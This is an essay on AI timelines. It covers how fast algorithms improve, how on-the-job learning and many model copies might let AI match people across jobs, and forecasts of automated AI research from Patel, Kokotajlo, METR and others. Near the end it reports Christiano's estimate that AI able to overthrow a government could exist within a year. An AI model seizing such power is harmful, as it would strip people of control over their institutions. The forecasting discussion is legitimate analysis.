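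Byrnes's own example shows how much else was involved. A small recent model called nanochat matches GPT-2, from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the reduction might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. He leaves out changes that don't show up as efficiency, such as training on human feedback, long reasoning and the use of tools. These took years to develop, and much of what people now use models for depends on them. Byrnes expects the work to be shorter for a brain-like system because it would need far less data and computing power, but whether it would need less is in dispute.

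Reasoning models brought the clearest recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared them with earlier models on four measures. Three showed a one-off jump, then progress about two to three times as fast as before, much like the pattern after AlexNet. Those three focus heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated on training for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI may have missed a change. Several other things changed in the same months, including how much computing power models used to answer each question, so we can't credit the whole jump to one idea.

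Sutskever is right that the first demonstrations of AlexNet and the transformer needed few processors. He told Patel that the reasoning behind OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models, wasn't the most compute-heavy work either. But o1 started from a model whose pretraining had already used a lot of compute, so AlexNet and the transformer are better examples of a discovery that needed little. He also acknowledged that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas they couldn't prove, because their computers could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone.

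Patel asked how SSI, if it had 50 promising ideas, would know which was the next transformer without testing them at the scale that larger companies can afford. By public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that the larger companies divide their computers among many projects, and that SSI had enough to convince itself and others that its approach was correct. Gundlach and colleagues' results make Patel's question harder to dismiss, because if a new design's advantage grows with scale, a small test may not distinguish a great idea from several good ones.

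The same results provide the best historical argument for a sudden jump. The transformer's advantage took years to grow because companies first had to build the computers that revealed it. Those computers now exist. On these estimates, if researchers had kept using LSTMs and discovered the transformer only in 2023, they could have gained a factor of about 352 with their next large training run. A new design discovered today could bring a similarly abrupt gain if it runs well on present chips and its advantage also grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested did not have an advantage that grows with scale.

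## If a machine learned as well as a person, how soon would it match people across jobs?

Sutskever doesn't expect the first machine with human-like learning to know how to do every job. He told Patel to imagine a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager to work but knows very little, and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. After its release, the system would learn each job by doing it, through trial and error. He thought the term "AGI" had made this hard to see because it suggests a mind that can already do everything. By that standard a person isn't an AGI either, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and pick it up as they go.

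Human-level performance would therefore come some time after human-level learning. Patel guessed that new staff at SSI become productive within about six months, but a 15-year-old needs well over a decade to become a surgeon. A machine that learned no faster than people would still need years before it could do much skilled work. People who expect it to take far less time mostly point out that many copies of the machine could work at once.

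### Copies that share what they learn

Ngo's 2020 essay gave replication and cultural learning as two ways AI systems could go from human-level to superhuman ability. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained a model can then run a great many copies. The copies could divide up a task too big for any one of them. Through cultural learning, they could also build on each other's discoveries, as people do.

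In an essay on his timelines, Patel (2025) imagined copies of one model working in different jobs throughout the economy, each learning as it goes, with its developer merging what they learn. The model would then be learning every job at the same time, which people can't do because they can't merge their minds. Patel argued that such a system might soon amount to a superintelligence, even if nobody improved its algorithms any further. In the more familiar scenario, AI systems become good at AI research and design better successors. A fast learner could bring about both scenarios, since AI research is one of the jobs it could learn.

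Companies may already have enough computers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a reply to the essay that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime of learning, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷. One such run would use as much computation as more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt wrote that if a machine learned as efficiently as the best human learners and needed no more computation than a brain, it would be vastly superhuman almost immediately.

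AI companies also make little use of the experience their models get from serving users. Patel wrote in his June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that serving users takes 30% to 50% of a leading laboratory's computing power but does almost nothing to improve the model. He compared today's models to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom case studies but has never been allowed to take an internship.

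### How long would one job take?

A rough calculation shows how much copying could help. It needs four assumptions:

- A person takes T months to become useful in the job. Let T be 6.
- N copies start the same job in different companies. Let N be 1,000.
- A share w of the learning has to wait for events, such as customers' reactions to a new product. Let w be 25%.
- Of the rest, a share p is the same in every company, so the copies can divide it up and pool the results. Let p be 80%. Each copy learns the remaining 20% for itself, at a person's pace.

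The time until the copies are useful is then

T × [w + (1 − w) × (1 − p + p ÷ N)]

Waiting takes 1.5 months and learning about the particular company takes 0.9 months. The part that copies can share would take one person 3.6 months, but a thousand copies get through it in less than three hours. The total is 2.4 months. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Time until useful |
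|---|---|
| None | 2.4 months |
| 10 copies | 2.8 months |
| 1 million copies | 2.4 months |
| Copies can pool only 50% | 3.8 months |
| Copies can pool 95% | 1.7 months |
| 50% of the learning has to wait | 3.6 months |
| 5% of the learning has to wait | 1.4 months |
| A job that takes a person five years to learn | 24 months |

The number of copies has the least effect on how soon the machine would match people. Within a job, that time depends mainly on how much of the learning requires waiting or applies to only one company, because extra copies can't shorten either part. Differences between jobs come mostly from how long a person needs to learn each one. The copies can learn all jobs in parallel, so matching people across most work would take roughly as long as learning the slowest job included in that work.

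The formula overstates how much large numbers of copies would learn, since it assumes that each one learns something different. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel suggested that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work and the next thousand less, and doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He thought learning might follow a power law in the number of copies. If what they learned together grew as the number of copies to the power 0.1, for example, ten times as many copies would learn only 26% more.

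Copying helps more with later recruits. A copy that starts work after the first thousand have finished could begin with everything they pooled, including lessons they had to wait months to learn. If 80% of those lessons also apply at every company, the new copy would need only 1.2 months to learn what is specific to its own.

All these shares are guesses, and nobody has measured them for a real job. The timeline also starts only when companies put a working system into jobs, which could be years after someone discovers how to build it.

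### Experience that nobody can speed up

The share that has to wait is probably small for a bookkeeper and large for a chief executive. Patel's June 2026 essay explains why such experience is a problem for present methods. He asked why models had improved more slowly at using ordinary websites and programs than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He answered that a subject has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run the same situation thousands of times. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same coding task in identical sandboxes, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept repeating the same checkout.

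Developers can get around this by building imitations of popular websites, and Patel expected AI to get good at building them. He saw no such solution for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign, where results come slowly and nobody can replay events. To learn these tasks, a system would have to learn a lot from a few ambiguous experiences, as people do.

Patel also set out the best reply, which is that models might not need lasting changes to their weights if broad practice teaches them to learn quickly enough within a session, as laboratories are betting. An employee's first six months could then fit into the material the model is given in that session. But six months is about a thousand working hours, which at 150 words a minute comes to 9 million words, not counting anything the employee sees. Amodei has remarked that models can get worse when given more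 text than they were trained to handle, and Patel took this as a sign that practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones.

Much of what an employee learns is also hard to write down. Patel's 2025 essay compares current models to a series of saxophone students. After each student's first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one. Nobody learns the saxophone by reading instructions, however good they are. Patel had seen something similar when programming with Claude Code. They would work out an improvement together, and Claude Code would later undo it because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

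Better notes have not removed the problem. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from August 2026, reports that learning after release still depends on stored text files, and that Claude's memory often brings up irrelevant facts. The essay describes the goal as a remote worker whose weights change every night and who remembers what went wrong in a task 200 days ago. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas had predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026, but by August no product described in the Pathways AI essay had done so.

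### Combining what the copies know

The calculation assumes that copies can pool what they learn, but this could be difficult. If one copy learns accountancy and another learns nursing, training changes many of the same weights in each, so averaging them may damage both skills. Transformer reports that even a single large language model still suffers from catastrophic interference when it learns something new. Human brains seem to avoid this partly by storing new memories separately, in the hippocampus, while the cortex changes more slowly.

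A company could instead collect the records of what every copy did and train one model on all of them. The experiments on mixing subjects suggest that this would damage old skills less than learning one job after another. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects something like this. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, he described a company that retrains its model on new experience from real jobs every week, later every day, and only afterwards finds a more elegant method.

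This would give up some of the speed of learning within a session, and the company would also need the records. A law firm is unlikely to let its AI supplier pass on what a copy learned from confidential cases to a copy at a rival firm, so how much of their learning the copies could pool would depend on contracts as well as engineering.

Sutskever had another reason to doubt that one model would end up doing everything. He expected competition to push companies to specialise, so that one would have the best AI for litigation and another would lead in some other complicated field. Patel objected that a company with a human-like learner could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said his strong intuition was that it wouldn't happen, because a company wouldn't want to relearn what a rival had already spent a huge amount of computing power and experience learning.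 If he's right, machines could still match people across most jobs, but it would take several companies' systems to cover them.

### Cost, physical work and slow employers

Greenblatt's estimate can also be an argument for delay. He thought that if human-like learning led so directly to vastly superhuman systems, there was probably some limitation. Machines might learn less efficiently than that, or might need more computation for each experience. If a machine needed 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would provide about three lifetimes of learning instead of 3,000. He warned that learning on the job would then transform things more slowly than Patel supposed.

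Luna, the agent that managed Andon Labs' shop, cost about $4,000 a month to run. That is cheap compared with a good manager's salary, but a lot to pay a beginner who loses money. Prices may fall, but a system that updated its weights separately for each customer would probably cost more to run than one that uses the same weights for everyone.

Physical work would take longer. Sutskever said that robots can become dexterous with a huge amount of practice in simulation, but that teaching a real robot a new skill as quickly as a person learns it seemed far out of reach. But Douglas expected robotics to start working much sooner than people thought. Most forecasts cover only work that someone can do at a computer, while many jobs, such as running a shop, also involve physical work.

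Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects employers to be the main source of delay. In a July 2026 talk, reproduced in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He told an interviewer the same month that the economic effects of a new ability will take decades because so much has to go right first (Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*). He relies mainly on the history of electricity and earlier industrial revolutions.

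Patel disagreed about the cause. In 2025 he wrote that large companies were holding back because it was hard to get normal human work out of language models, not because their managers were too stodgy. If he is right, a system that learned like an employee would spread much faster than current AI has. Electricity is also an imperfect comparison, since companies had to rebuild their factories to use it well, while a good learner could adapt to the workplace as it is.

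Slow adoption could limit the abilities of Sutskever's learner, because it can't learn a job that nobody gives it. But the calculation suggests that the delay would be short. A hundred placements in a profession would teach the model nearly as much as a million, and it should be possible to find a hundred willing employers. Cautious firms could therefore delay the effect on the economy by many years without delaying the model's abilities much.

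### Patel's forecasts

In a 2025 essay, Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his tastes and his audience as well as a human editor would. He expected limited effects until then, and thought that if AI progress had stopped completely in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He also expected plenty of warning, because companies would release a broken early version of continual learning before a good one.

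In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) found it odd that people who thought a human-like learner was close were also enthusiastic about building practice tasks for every skill, since such a learner wouldn't need them. He expected AGI within a decade or two, in the form of billions of copies that merge what they learn.

HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Dwarkesh Patel was describing systems that match people in every intellectual field as "a couple years away". In November, The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quoted his prediction that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. His earlier forecast of 2032 was for AI that learns like a person, while the 2030 forecast is for AI that performs like an expert. But in 2025 he thought expert performance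 depended on learning like a person, so his forecast is now at least two years earlier.

Some of what influenced him is hard for outsiders to assess. For example, he mentioned an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months, but who couldn't say what the evidence was.

Amodei had doubted all along that AI needed to learn the way people do. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Zvi, 2026) summarises Amodei's February view that human-style learning was an interesting puzzle but probably didn't matter, because learning within a session falls somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. Amodei gave a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and thought it would probably take only a few. His main doubt was about work that is hard to check.

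### Forecasts based on automated research

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect a human-like learner to come first. In its forecasts AI takes over programming, then AI research, and then the rest of white-collar work. It uses three milestones:

- With an automated coder, a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, it would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI.
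- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task.

In a 2025 comment, Kokotajlo mostly agreed with Patel about programming, but he gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as people do by the end of 2028, rather than Patel's 2032. He thought automated programmers and researchers would speed up AI research so much that ideas which seemed likely to come in 2032 would arrive within months. Greenblatt also expected machines to automate AI research before they matched the best human learners.

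The group's forecasts changed several times in a year:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates, but slower progress after the automated coder |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027, and a 35% to 65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

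The first row comes from The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* and the second from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

In August, the AI Futures Project explained a simple version of its method, which starts with how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate was a factor of 2. The extra speed (the factor minus 1) was doubling about every five months, and he thought an automated coder would mean a factor of 20. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. If the extra speed doubled every three and a half months, the date would be around November 2027. The estimates rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may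 overrate how much AI helps them.

The slower progress after that point came from correcting the model, which had left out that developers have to train a new system before they can benefit from most software improvements. Even in the field where AI has the most advantages, then, some learning has to wait. In a quarter of the simulated futures, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and the top-expert-dominating AI, in case other steps have to happen one after another.

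The large change in November followed a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November.

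They then tried several ways of projecting the new figure. The full model, restricted to simulated futures that matched the figure, projected a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Eli Lifland's median estimate moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Other forecasters changed their estimates less or used different methods. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought people should have changed their minds months earlier. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year. In February, before the METR report on Anthropic, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99%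 AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used 8 adjustable quantities, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. METR noted that changing one of those 33 could move the predicted date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The METR estimate is good evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research, but it is less informative about other jobs. AI research happens on computers, leaves detailed records and often gives results within days, so learning from it rarely requires a long wait. Lifland said in August that the group's model assumed progress in data would keep pace with progress in algorithms, and guessed that a more realistic model would give somewhat later dates. The delay could be longer than Lifland guessed if the missing data are the results of lawsuits, product launches and hiring decisions, because even a superhuman AI researcher would have to wait for those results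 or learn from far fewer of them.
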